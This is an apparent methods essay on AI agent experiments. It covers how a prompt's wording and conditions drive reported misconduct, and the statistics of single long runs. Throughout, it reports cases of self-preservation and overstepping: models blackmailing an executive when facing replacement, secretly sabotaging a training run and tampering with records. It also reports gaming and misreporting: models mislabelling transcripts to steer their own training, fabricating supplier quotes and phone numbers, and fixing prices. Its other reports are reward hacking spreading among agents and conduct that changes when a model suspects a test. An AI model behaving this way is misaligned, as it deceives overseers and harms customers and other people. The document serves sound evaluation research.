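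Comparisons between models in the simulation are more useful because the models face the same situation. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview had all lied about refunds, formed cartels or used their control of supplies to dictate a rival's prices. Of these behaviours, Opus 4.8 showed only price-fixing, and less often. The next model, Claude Fable 5, partly returned to the earlier behaviour. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that it told a supplier about a lower quote that didn't exist and planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock. In five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals and GPT-5.5 never did.

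An order to maximise money therefore doesn't force a model to collude. How much the models differ is less certain. In separate business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. Fable 5 also had more opportunities to collude, because it sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents. However, Andon Labs found that the share of its emails devoted to coordination was also more than double that of Opus 4.8.

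A small change in the goal can change which kind of misconduct helps an agent achieve it. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Andon Labs told Claude Opus 5 and its competitors to make more money than the other models. Opus 5 invented supplier bids, ignored customers who were owed refunds and broke agreements with its rivals. If the goal is only a large balance, an agent has some reason to keep a profitable agreement, but if it has to finish ahead of the others, it gains by breaking the agreement at the right moment.

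None of these reports includes a test of the same models in the same simulation with an instruction to run an honest and profitable business. That comparison would settle how much the original instruction matters.

### Threats, conflicting goals and one changed sentence

*Agentic Misalignment*, Anthropic's best-known study of harmful behaviour by agents, varied the situation the models faced. Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave models control of a fictional company's email and put them under two kinds of pressure. In some versions, the company's plans conflicted with the goal in the agent's instructions. In others, the company was about to replace the agent. The team also tested a version with both pressures and one with neither.

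Under both pressures, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed an executive in 96% of runs. Either pressure alone produced harmful behaviour in some models. When the team removed both pressures from a scenario about leaking confidential documents but left the agent's access unchanged, only one model leaked anything, in 1% of runs. The pressures in the scenario therefore caused the behaviour.

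The team also sorted the runs by what Claude Opus 4 wrote about its situation. It blackmailed someone in 55.1% of runs where it stated that the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of runs where it stated that it was in a test. This makes it hard to dismiss the blackmail as play-acting. But the team did not assign the belief at random, so whatever led the model to call a scenario real may also have made blackmail more likely.

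A few weeks later, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute published the main critique of such work, *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025). It compares studies of AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. The ape researchers often relied on striking anecdotes, read human intentions into the animals' behaviour, and had no clear theory of what would count as language. Summerfield and colleagues see the same habits in research on scheming. They ask for control conditions, hypotheses stated in advance, and less use of words such as "wants" and "pretends" where a plainer explanation would do.

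The blackmail study had a control condition, and a rare but disastrous behaviour is worth knowing about even if the scenario is contrived, because someone may one day give an agent a real job with the same pressures. These are good reasons to take the result seriously, but the 96% figure is not an estimate of how often agents blackmail people.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) are more careful about this in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a follow-up from the same line of research. They found their scenarios by searching for failures and adjusting the details until they got some. They ran each scenario 20 times per model, which they consider enough to show that a behaviour recurs but not enough to rank models. They also warn that a low rate may only mean they didn't find the version of the scenario that would have made that model fail.

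In one scenario, the agent had to carry out a training run for an AI company. According to its instructions, it had worked on the project for two months and had become the team's unofficial technical lead. Old messages showed that it had objected to the run, been overruled and lost some of its posting rights. None of this had happened to the model; the scenario supplied the character, the grievance and a reason to act. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the work in 11 of 20 runs. Ten of the other eleven models never did so in 200 runs, and the eleventh did so once, although many of them interfered openly. The scenario gave the agent reasons to interfere, but whether it did so secretly depended largely on the model.

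In another scenario, a founder closing a company asked the agent to tidy up the company's files, which contained evidence of a suspicious payment. Agents tampered with the records in anywhere from 0 of 20 runs (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 20 of 20 (DeepSeek V4).

The study's strongest evidence comes from an experiment that changed one sentence of the prompt. Lynch and colleagues asked models to judge whether another model had followed its operator's instructions. The other model had refused on ethical grounds in all 18 transcripts, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". The standard prompt warned that transcripts with this label would help train future models not to behave that way. A second prompt attached the warning to the "compliant" label instead, and a third omitted it.

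With the standard prompt, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 calls. The rate fell to 16.7% with the warning reversed and to 27.8% with no warning. For Opus 4.8, reversing the warning reduced the rate from 74.4% to 3.3%. The transcripts and the right answer stayed the same, so the warning about consequences caused the difference.

The wording of the rule also mattered. When the team defined "non-compliant" more strictly but kept the standard warning, Mythos Preview's rate of wrong labels fell to 6.7%, and it usually declined to give a label instead. In a separate test, the team kept the loose rule but let the models choose "decline to label". Mythos Preview was still wrong 4.4% of the time, and Sonnet 4.6 was wrong 26.7% of the time. These errors are better evidence of a disposition than the original 85.6%, because the models could have honestly declined but gave a wrong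 label anyway.

Even a limit on answer length affected the measurement. Opus 4.8 often ran out of space before giving a label. When the team allowed it about three times as much text, its measured rate of wrong labels rose from 50.0% to 74.4%.

Models from other developers gave wrong labels in 1.1% to 14.4% of calls under the standard prompt. This comparison between companies is weaker because every transcript showed a Claude model refusing, on issues that Claude models tend to treat as morally important.

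### Societies made of agents

The influence of the brief is harder to see when many agents interact, because the result can look unplanned. Researchers often simulate a society with language models and report that polarisation, conformity or cooperation emerged. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) checks 576 such studies, from 350 papers, against six requirements. Agents should have varied profiles, interact with each other, keep memories, receive only minimal instructions, and not know what the experiment is about. Researchers who make claims about people should also compare their results with data from real societies.

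The audit found that 91.1% of the studies broke at least one of the six requirements and only 14 met them all. Half of the prompts (50.6%) imposed constraints that predetermined the outcome. In one study of how people come to believe fake news, for example, the researchers told the agents to "demonstrate confirmation bias". Studies of persuasion and debate did especially badly, with only 5.9% meeting the requirement for minimal instructions.

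Assigning a character to an agent can be a valid choice. If most agents in a game about sharing money are told to be selfish, the game can still show what happens in a group of selfish players, though it can't measure agents' general level of selfishness. A test of whether an irrelevant number biases an agent's estimate has to include the number, but it becomes a poor test if the prompt also tells the agent to pay attention to that number.

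The audit tested whether prompts gave the experiment away. Six leading models read the instructions and were asked what the study was for, and they answered correctly 65.2% of the time. Classic economics games were the easiest to recognise, and none of the studies of bargaining over a sum of money passed the test. The figure measures whether models can work out a study's purpose when asked, not whether they think about it during an experiment. The models tested were also from 2026, whereas some of the studies date from as early as 2022 and used weaker ones. In a pilot with older models and 39 papers, the figure was 50.8%. This is consistent with recognition rising, but the pilot covered a different set of studies.

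The team then repeated five well-known experiments with the requirements met. Several original findings disappeared or reversed, including one that messages decay as agents pass them along a chain and another about how friendships and hostilities in a network settle into balance. A rerun that corrects several faults at once shows that the first result was fragile, but not which fault produced it.

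The actions available to agents matter as much as the instructions. In Emergence World, a simulated society from 2026, the developer's menu of actions included theft and arson. Agents can't commit arson unless the simulation allows it, and listing it beside ordinary activities also suggests that residents do it. A crime count from such a world would be more informative if compared with one from a second world where agents had lawful ways to get the same things.

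The behaviour an agent sees from its teammates can also act as an instruction. Vaid reported 17 preregistered experiments in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (November 2026). Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the cheat did little to prevent copying, which suggests that agents followed the example even without a sign of approval. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

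Circumstances had a large effect here on models that otherwise behaved well, so a low rate of cheating in single-agent tests may not carry over to a team. This is also a reason to doubt accounts of a model's character that are based on one group, such as the AI Village's agents, who read each other's messages all day.

### Telling the agent about the test

An experimenter has to decide whether the brief should tell the agent that it is being evaluated. Kapoor and colleagues told their App Store agent that it was, partly because they think hiding this from a leading model is "increasingly a lost cause". Models are getting better at spotting tests, and because the team publishes its plans, a future agent could come across a description of its own evaluation while browsing the web.

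If the disclosure did encourage the agent to invent a phone number, it could have done so in at least two ways. The agent may have reasoned that a false number does no harm in a test, or it may have avoided asking for help because asking would count against it. In the second case, the experimenter could remove the penalty for asking and still disclose the test. Comparing runs with and without the disclosure, and with and without the penalty, would show which explanation is right.

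When an evaluation measures what an agent tends to do rather than what it can do, the agent's knowledge that it is being tested can change the behaviour being measured, for better or worse. Claude Opus 4 was much less likely to blackmail anyone in runs where it said it was in a test. In Vending-Bench, by contrast, Andon Labs quotes Fable 5 reasoning that it could skip a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". An experimenter therefore can't correct for awareness by assuming that real behaviour would be worse, or better.

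The excuse doesn't explain everything Fable 5 did, either. In one run it called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered it anyway, calling it "market stabilization". It also refused to commit insurance fraud when Andon Labs tried to get it to. If it had concluded that nothing in the simulation mattered, it would have had no reason to refuse. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids the misconduct that is easiest to detect, but warns against reading too much into one evaluation.

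Stated suspicion of a test is not a reliable guide either. In the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test in 12 of its 20 runs. It interfered secretly in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to mean much. A model may also suspect a test without writing it down.

Leaving the disclosure out of the brief is usually right for a study of tendencies, but the agent may still realise it is being tested. According to AI Engineer's listing of its talk, Andon Labs proposes either making simulations more realistic or putting agents in the real world. An agent dealing with real customers can't use the excuse that nobody is there, but those customers bear the consequences if it misbehaves, as the recipients of the AI Village's emails did. Withholding the purpose is also easier to defend than lying about the facts, because an agent that catches the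 lie has a new reason to act strangely.

### Changing one thing at a time

An experimenter who wants to attribute behaviour to a model should first write a neutral version of the brief, with a plain goal, no order to win at any cost and no assigned personality. Each further version changes only one element. The following versions for a simulated shop are invented examples.

| Element | Neutral version | Changed version | What a difference would show |
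|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Run the shop for a year and keep it solvent | Do whatever it takes to maximise the balance | How much the order to maximise adds |
| Rules | No mention of agreements with rivals | Do not agree prices with rivals | Whether the agent obeys an explicit ban |
| Other agents | Rivals never suggest fixing prices | One rival suggests it | Whether the agent joins a cartel that it would not start |
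| Disclosure | No mention of a test | This is a simulation, and no real person can lose money | How much knowledge of the simulation matters |

If an agent fixes prices only when the brief tells it to do whatever it takes to maximise profit, the report should include that condition when it describes the behaviour. Collusion under a neutral brief as well would be much stronger evidence about the model. Continued collusion despite an explicit ban is more worrying still, because the agent is then disobeying the brief.

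No version of a brief is perfectly neutral. When Lynch and colleagues removed the sentence about consequences, it was still clear that the labels were for training, so the model could infer that they would have some effect. Szeider's agents had no task, but their instructions still described them as designed for exploration. The neutral version is a point of comparison, and readers need its full text to judge how neutral it is.

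Changing one element of the brief at a time can also miss effects that appear only in combination. An agent might ignore a threat to replace it or a conflict over goals, but act when it faces both. Testing two elements fully takes four versions of the brief: one with neither, one with each alone, and one with both. Testing five takes 32, so the experimenter has to decide in advance which combinations matter.

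Some differences in behaviour will come from the brief's exact wording rather than its meaning. In *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026) set minimum conditions for using simulated societies, even to explore ideas. The observed pattern should survive rewording the prompt, repeating the run with different random choices, and switching to another model. The last condition is appropriate for claims about people or about agents in general. Someone studying one model's character needs only the first two, because other models should be expected to differ.

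Experimenters could easily check any of the versions above by rewording it. If two paraphrases of the neutral brief produce cartels in 10% and 40% of runs, a rise to 45% under the order to maximise is weak evidence that the order itself had an effect.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in a behaviour from 20% to 50% of runs, at the usual 5% significance level, an experimenter needs about 40 runs with each version of the brief. Few people have the budget for that when each run simulates a year, and nobody can do it with a real shop. But the choice that matters may take only a few minutes of the agent's time. The experimenter can save the state of one long run just before a rival proposes to fix prices, start 40 copies from that point with the neutral brief and 40 with the changed one, and stop each copy once it has answered the rival.

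## What a single long run can show

An experimenter can estimate how often an agent makes a particular decision by repeating it 40 times, but most well-known long runs happened only once. People still use them to claim that agents can do something, that they do it often, or that one model does it more than another. A single run can establish the first claim, provided somebody has checked that the event really happened and how much help the agent had. It is very weak evidence of how often the same thing would happen again, and it can't show that another model would have behaved differently.

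### The arithmetic of a few runs

If an agent attempts a task once and succeeds, its true success rate could be anywhere from 5% to 100%. A lower rate would give that success less than a one-in-twenty chance, which is the usual cut-off for calling an explanation too unlikely. If the agent fails instead, its true success rate could still be as high as 95%.

A clean record is also less reassuring than it looks. If an agent misbehaves with probability q, it gets through n independent runs without misbehaving with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that the record leaves open:

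q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For ten clean runs, q is 26%, so the agent might still misbehave in about one run in four. It takes 59 clean runs to bring q below 5%.

METR accepted tasks where success would be scary or failure would be comforting. One success may be enough to scare people, but an experimenter needs to see an agent fail 59 times in a row to be 95% confident that it succeeds less than 5% of the time.

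Comparing models is harder still. If one model succeeds in three runs out of five and another in one out of five, the difference could easily be due to chance. Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.52, which means that two equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven about half the time. With five runs each, one model needs at least four more successes than the other for p to fall below the usual 5% threshold. If the true success rates were 60% and 20%, an experimenter would need roughly 25 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

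These calculations assume that the runs are independent, but the many actions within one long run are not independent of each other. For example, the false claims about Heifer International in the AI Village's emails all came from one agent's misreading of one rejection. Counting each email as a separate observation would greatly exaggerate the evidence.

### How much repeated runs differ

Such wide margins matter more because agents often act differently when they repeat a task. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, using three models and two scaffolds. They ran every configuration ten times. The overall score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on which of the ten runs they used.

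A score averaged over 500 tasks hides most of the variation on each task. On one scaffold, a model called DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% of them at least once but only 15.5% every time. It solved about 37% on some attempts but not others, so a single attempt at one of those tasks could have shown either result. The same was true of 27% of tasks for Devstral-2, the strongest of the three models.

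Runs of the same task differed even when the models were set to always choose the most likely next word, because the software and hardware running them introduce small variations. Two runs often diverged within the first few percent of the text and then followed different strategies.

Scores on office tasks are also unstable. In an expense-reimbursement task from *SaaS-Bench* (2026), Qwen scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. Gemini scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. Doubao scored 0.10 all three times, which suggests that something reliably stopped it. Someone who ran each model once could have ranked Qwen and Gemini in either order.

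Even many repetitions leave some doubt about an agent's success rate on a single task. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) describes an experiment with 64 attempts at each question. If an agent succeeds half the time, the margin of error after 64 attempts is still about 12 percentage points either way.

Better models have not solved the problem. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each task five times, using 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants, and 26 from τ-bench, which simulates customer service. They scored the consistency of results on each task as

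(2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of runs that succeeded. The score is 1 if all five runs agree, 0.36 if four do and 0.04 if the split is three to two. An agent whose results were coin tosses would average 0.2, because five tosses sometimes agree by luck.

Consistency was low for all the models. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but in a different order. Overall reliability, which also covers abilities such as handling reworded instructions, improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, although accuracy rose much faster. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

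All of these tasks are much shorter than a week-long project. Longer runs might vary more, because early differences have more time to grow, or less, because the agent has more time to notice a mistake.

### The same fundraiser a year apart

In 2025 and again in 2026, the AI Village staff asked the agents to choose a charity together and raise as much money for it as they could. The first group raised $1,984, and the second, which used much more capable models, raised $510.

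Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* describes the first campaign, which ran for 30 days at about two hours a day. It began with four agents, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 and GPT-4o. They raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did most of the useful work. It set up the donation page, ran a Twitter account, sent out a press release and answered questions from the public.

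The other agents achieved less. Reddit suspended o1 for being a bot, and GPT-4o kept pausing itself. According to the machine-written account in AI Digest's *Collaboratively choose a charity and raise as much money as you can*, several agents typed the subject of an email into the recipient field. The staff replaced three of the four models during the campaign, so even the 2025 result came from a changing team.

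Viewers both helped and hindered the agents through the chat. They pointed out mistakes, such as a thank-you email that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had addressed to an invented recipient. They also persuaded agents to play Wordle, watch cat videos and give maths lessons in Spanish.

The second campaign, for Doctors Without Borders, had about a dozen agents. In *More capable AI, less money raised*, Tekofsky (2026) says the staff aimed for a similar number of hours. The agents produced several websites, a promotional video and a quiz. Tekofsky considers this work more impressive than the previous year's, but only 17 people donated.

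Tekofsky's main explanation is that people were less excited to follow along. The chat was now closed to them, and an AI-run fundraiser was less novel because many people had begun using agents at work. The agents also aimed most of their promotion at other AIs. They had spent the previous week on social networks for agents and kept posting there. On one blogging platform, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments.

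The rules had also changed. *$205 Raised for Doctors Without Borders* (Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2026), a post by one of the agents, reports that Binksmith had banned unsolicited outreach to people, including posts on some websites. The staff then added the tool for requesting approval, but a bug lost all the requests from its first day.

The agents also had the wrong target. They had mistaken $232, a figure on a page left over from the first campaign, for the previous year's total. According to the machine-written account in AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase*, they were celebrating that they had beaten it when Binksmith told them the true figure. They had about $300 by then.

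| What changed | 2025 | 2026 | Could a better brief have fixed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous total | None | Agents believed it was $232 | Yes, by stating the true figure |
| Audience | Mostly people | Mostly other agents | Yes, by asking for donations from the public |
| Charity | Two health charities | Doctors Without Borders | Yes, by naming the same charities |
| Contacting strangers | Allowed | Needed approval | Partly, by listing the permitted channels at the start |
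| People in the chat | Yes | No | No, but the staff could have kept the same rule |
| Novelty | High | Lower | No |
| Other agents online | Few | Whole social networks of them | No |

A better brief would have made the second campaign more informative, but it might not have raised much more money. After learning the true figure, the agents collected only about $210 more, even though they added games, videos and a poem that would unlock at $500. The machine-written account suggests that donations depended on individuals happening to find the campaign. One supporter tested the website unpaid and told GPT-5.4 that it could open a YouTube channel, which it had assumed was impossible.

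With so few donors, the total also depended heavily on luck. A single $1,500 gift would have reversed the comparison between the two years.

Tekofsky calls the Village a field experiment, closer to anthropology than to a laboratory test, and doesn't conclude that older models are better fundraisers. Tekofsky also notes that the first AI-run fundraiser can happen only once. To remove the effects of novelty and of other agents online, staff would have had to run the old and new models at the same time, under the same rules. But the two campaigns might then have competed for the same donors, and there would still have been only one result for each team.

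The second campaign does show that agents can raise just over $500 from 17 people even when they are not free to approach strangers. That makes a target like $500 from ten donors look less unrealistic, although the Village had built up followers over a year and most experimenters would start with none.

### A mailing list that never existed

In the spring of 2025, the Village's agents set out to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* reports that o3, which was in charge of finding a venue, invented a budget and a phone. It then told the others about a mailing list of 93 people and asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to look it up. Claude took this as an instruction to create a file, and created an empty one with "Mailing-List-Export-93" in its name.

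All four agents spent the next four days trying to recover the list. Several people in the chat told them repeatedly that it had never existed, but the agents kept searching. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild it from its mailbox and produced a list of the other agents and the Village's helpdesk. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's version also included three venues. The agents finally accepted that there was no list, and 23 people came to the event.

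AI Digest suspects that the agents accepted o3's claim without checking it and recorded it in their memories as fact. If so, counting four agents with a false belief would count one error four times. The episode is also poor evidence of how well Claude Opus 4 can organise an event, because the model spent those days looking for something another agent had made up.

The staff have given a few of the Village's goals to agents working alone to find out how much the group affects results. Tekofsky reports that these agents were typically about as effective as the whole Village. This suggests that the benefits of working together roughly offset the time lost to distractions and false beliefs. But Tekofsky gives no figures for these few solo runs.

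An agent's own notes can mislead it too. According to the AI Village newsletter's FAQ, an agent whose memory grows too long has to rewrite it. In the 2026 fundraiser, Gemini 3.1 Pro saw that agents on social networks were talking in circles and wrote down which threads to avoid. When it later condensed its memory, it turned this sensible note into a warning that reading those threads could cause "context collapse within the simulation". Someone who saw only the final version might have reported that Gemini models tend towards conspiracy theories.

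Running a model with an empty memory can help show whether a habit comes from the model or from its notes. The AI Village staff gave o3 an empty memory and asked it to create a Twitter account. When it got stuck, it made up a placeholder name and password. In another test with empty memories, it built a personal website about a fictional man called Alex Doe. The other models did not share this habit of inventing details and then forgetting that they were false. These tests are better evidence about o3 than the mailing list, because nothing in its memory could have prompted the behaviour.

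### Logs too long to read

A single run can show that an event is possible only if someone notices the event. The first fundraiser produced 60 hours of footage on five channels, and the staff relied on automatic summaries to find patterns. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the record of one long task can contain hundreds of millions of tokens, and that no analysis of it can count as complete.

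The Village's search for deliberate deception shows how easily people can miss rare events. The staff had noticed no clear case until they searched the 109,000 reasoning summaries and found 64, or about one in 1,700. A person who read 1,000 summaries chosen at random would have had a 56% chance of finding none.

Reading the logs can also change how an evaluator interprets a clean final result. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in their research experiment where a subagent invented or misrepresented results. The main agent, which was instructed to check the subagents' work, caught all five, so the finished papers contained no trace of them.

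The Village has released its logs and offered outsiders money to study them. AI Digest's *Interactive AI explainers* page lists the winners of a hackathon and grants of $1,000 to $6,000 for analysing the Village's data. More readers will find more events, but those events will still come from a single run.

### When one success is enough

Kapoor and colleagues accept that their experiments are easy to dismiss because each has a sample of one, but they defend the experiments as early warnings. A warning only has to show that something is possible, and their App Store run did that.

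This defence works best when attempts are cheap and failures have minor consequences. Suppose the App Store agent's true success rate were only 5%, the lowest rate consistent with its one success. At about $25 an attempt, a spammer could make 60 attempts for about $1,500 and expect three published apps, unless Apple blocked the accounts first. Apple therefore had reason to act without knowing the true rate.

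The defence is weaker when every failure matters. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works alone. A company deciding whether to let an agent issue refunds needs to know how often the agent makes mistakes, which one successful week can't show.

A single failure also can't rule out a risk. If the App Store agent had failed, Apple would have learned very little about whether a spammer's tenth attempt might succeed.

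### Getting more from one run

Kirgis and colleagues' survey of their co-authors shows why predictions are worth writing down before a run. Seven of the eleven who answered one question expected the agent to select favourable results or analyse the data until something looked significant, but the logs showed nearly the opposite. Ten of twelve correctly predicted that agents would take shortcuts a skilled researcher would avoid.

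Milestones can show which part of a result depended on the agent. The fundraiser's staff could have recorded when the donation page went live, when the first stranger visited, when the first stranger donated and when the tenth did. The 2026 agents might have reached the first milestone faster than their predecessors and the last one more slowly. That would suggest they had trouble reaching people rather than building a campaign, a difference the total alone can't show.

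If there is money for a second full run, the experimenter has to choose what, if anything, to change. An identical repeat gives some idea of how much luck affected the result. Kirgis and colleagues instead changed both the model and the scaffold, and saw most of the same failures. This makes it unlikely that one faulty scaffold explains those failures, but if the second agent had succeeded, it would have been unclear which change was responsible.

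There were five runs, including the early trials. Even if all five had been identical attempts, five failures would still be consistent with a success rate of up to 45%. The expert reviewers' low grades are stronger evidence than the number of failures, because the papers they reviewed fell far short of acceptance.

Branching from a saved state takes fewer resources than repeating a whole project, and it can also help find the step that decided a run. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) restores the exact state at various points and lets fresh copies of the agent continue from each one. The share of copies that succeed estimates the agent's chance of success at that point. To identify a point of no return, the method runs up to 24 copies and requires 95% confidence that the chance of success has fallen below 15%.

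One extra copy of a run is not enough to show that a particular step changed the outcome. In an example from *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), an agent read a test file early on and went on to fix a bug, while a copy that read the documentation instead failed. According to the paper, this single pair can't establish that reading the test file made the difference, because the two runs might have ended differently anyway.

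Branching also has limits that more copies won't remove. If 30 of 40 copies fix prices when a rival suggests it, the experimenter knows roughly how often the agent agrees in that situation, but not how often the situation arises. The method needs an environment that software can restore, and its agents run without network access. Software can't reset the public's interest in a fundraiser or return an app to Apple's review queue as if it were new.

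For runs in the real world, the experimenter can instead recreate just the decisive step. The App Store agent invented a phone number once, so we don't know how often agents would do this. An experimenter could give 40 fresh agents a mock version of Apple's form, leave the phone number out of the brief, and count how many ask for it, leave the field blank, or make one up. Each attempt should take only a few minutes, and no false number would reach Apple.
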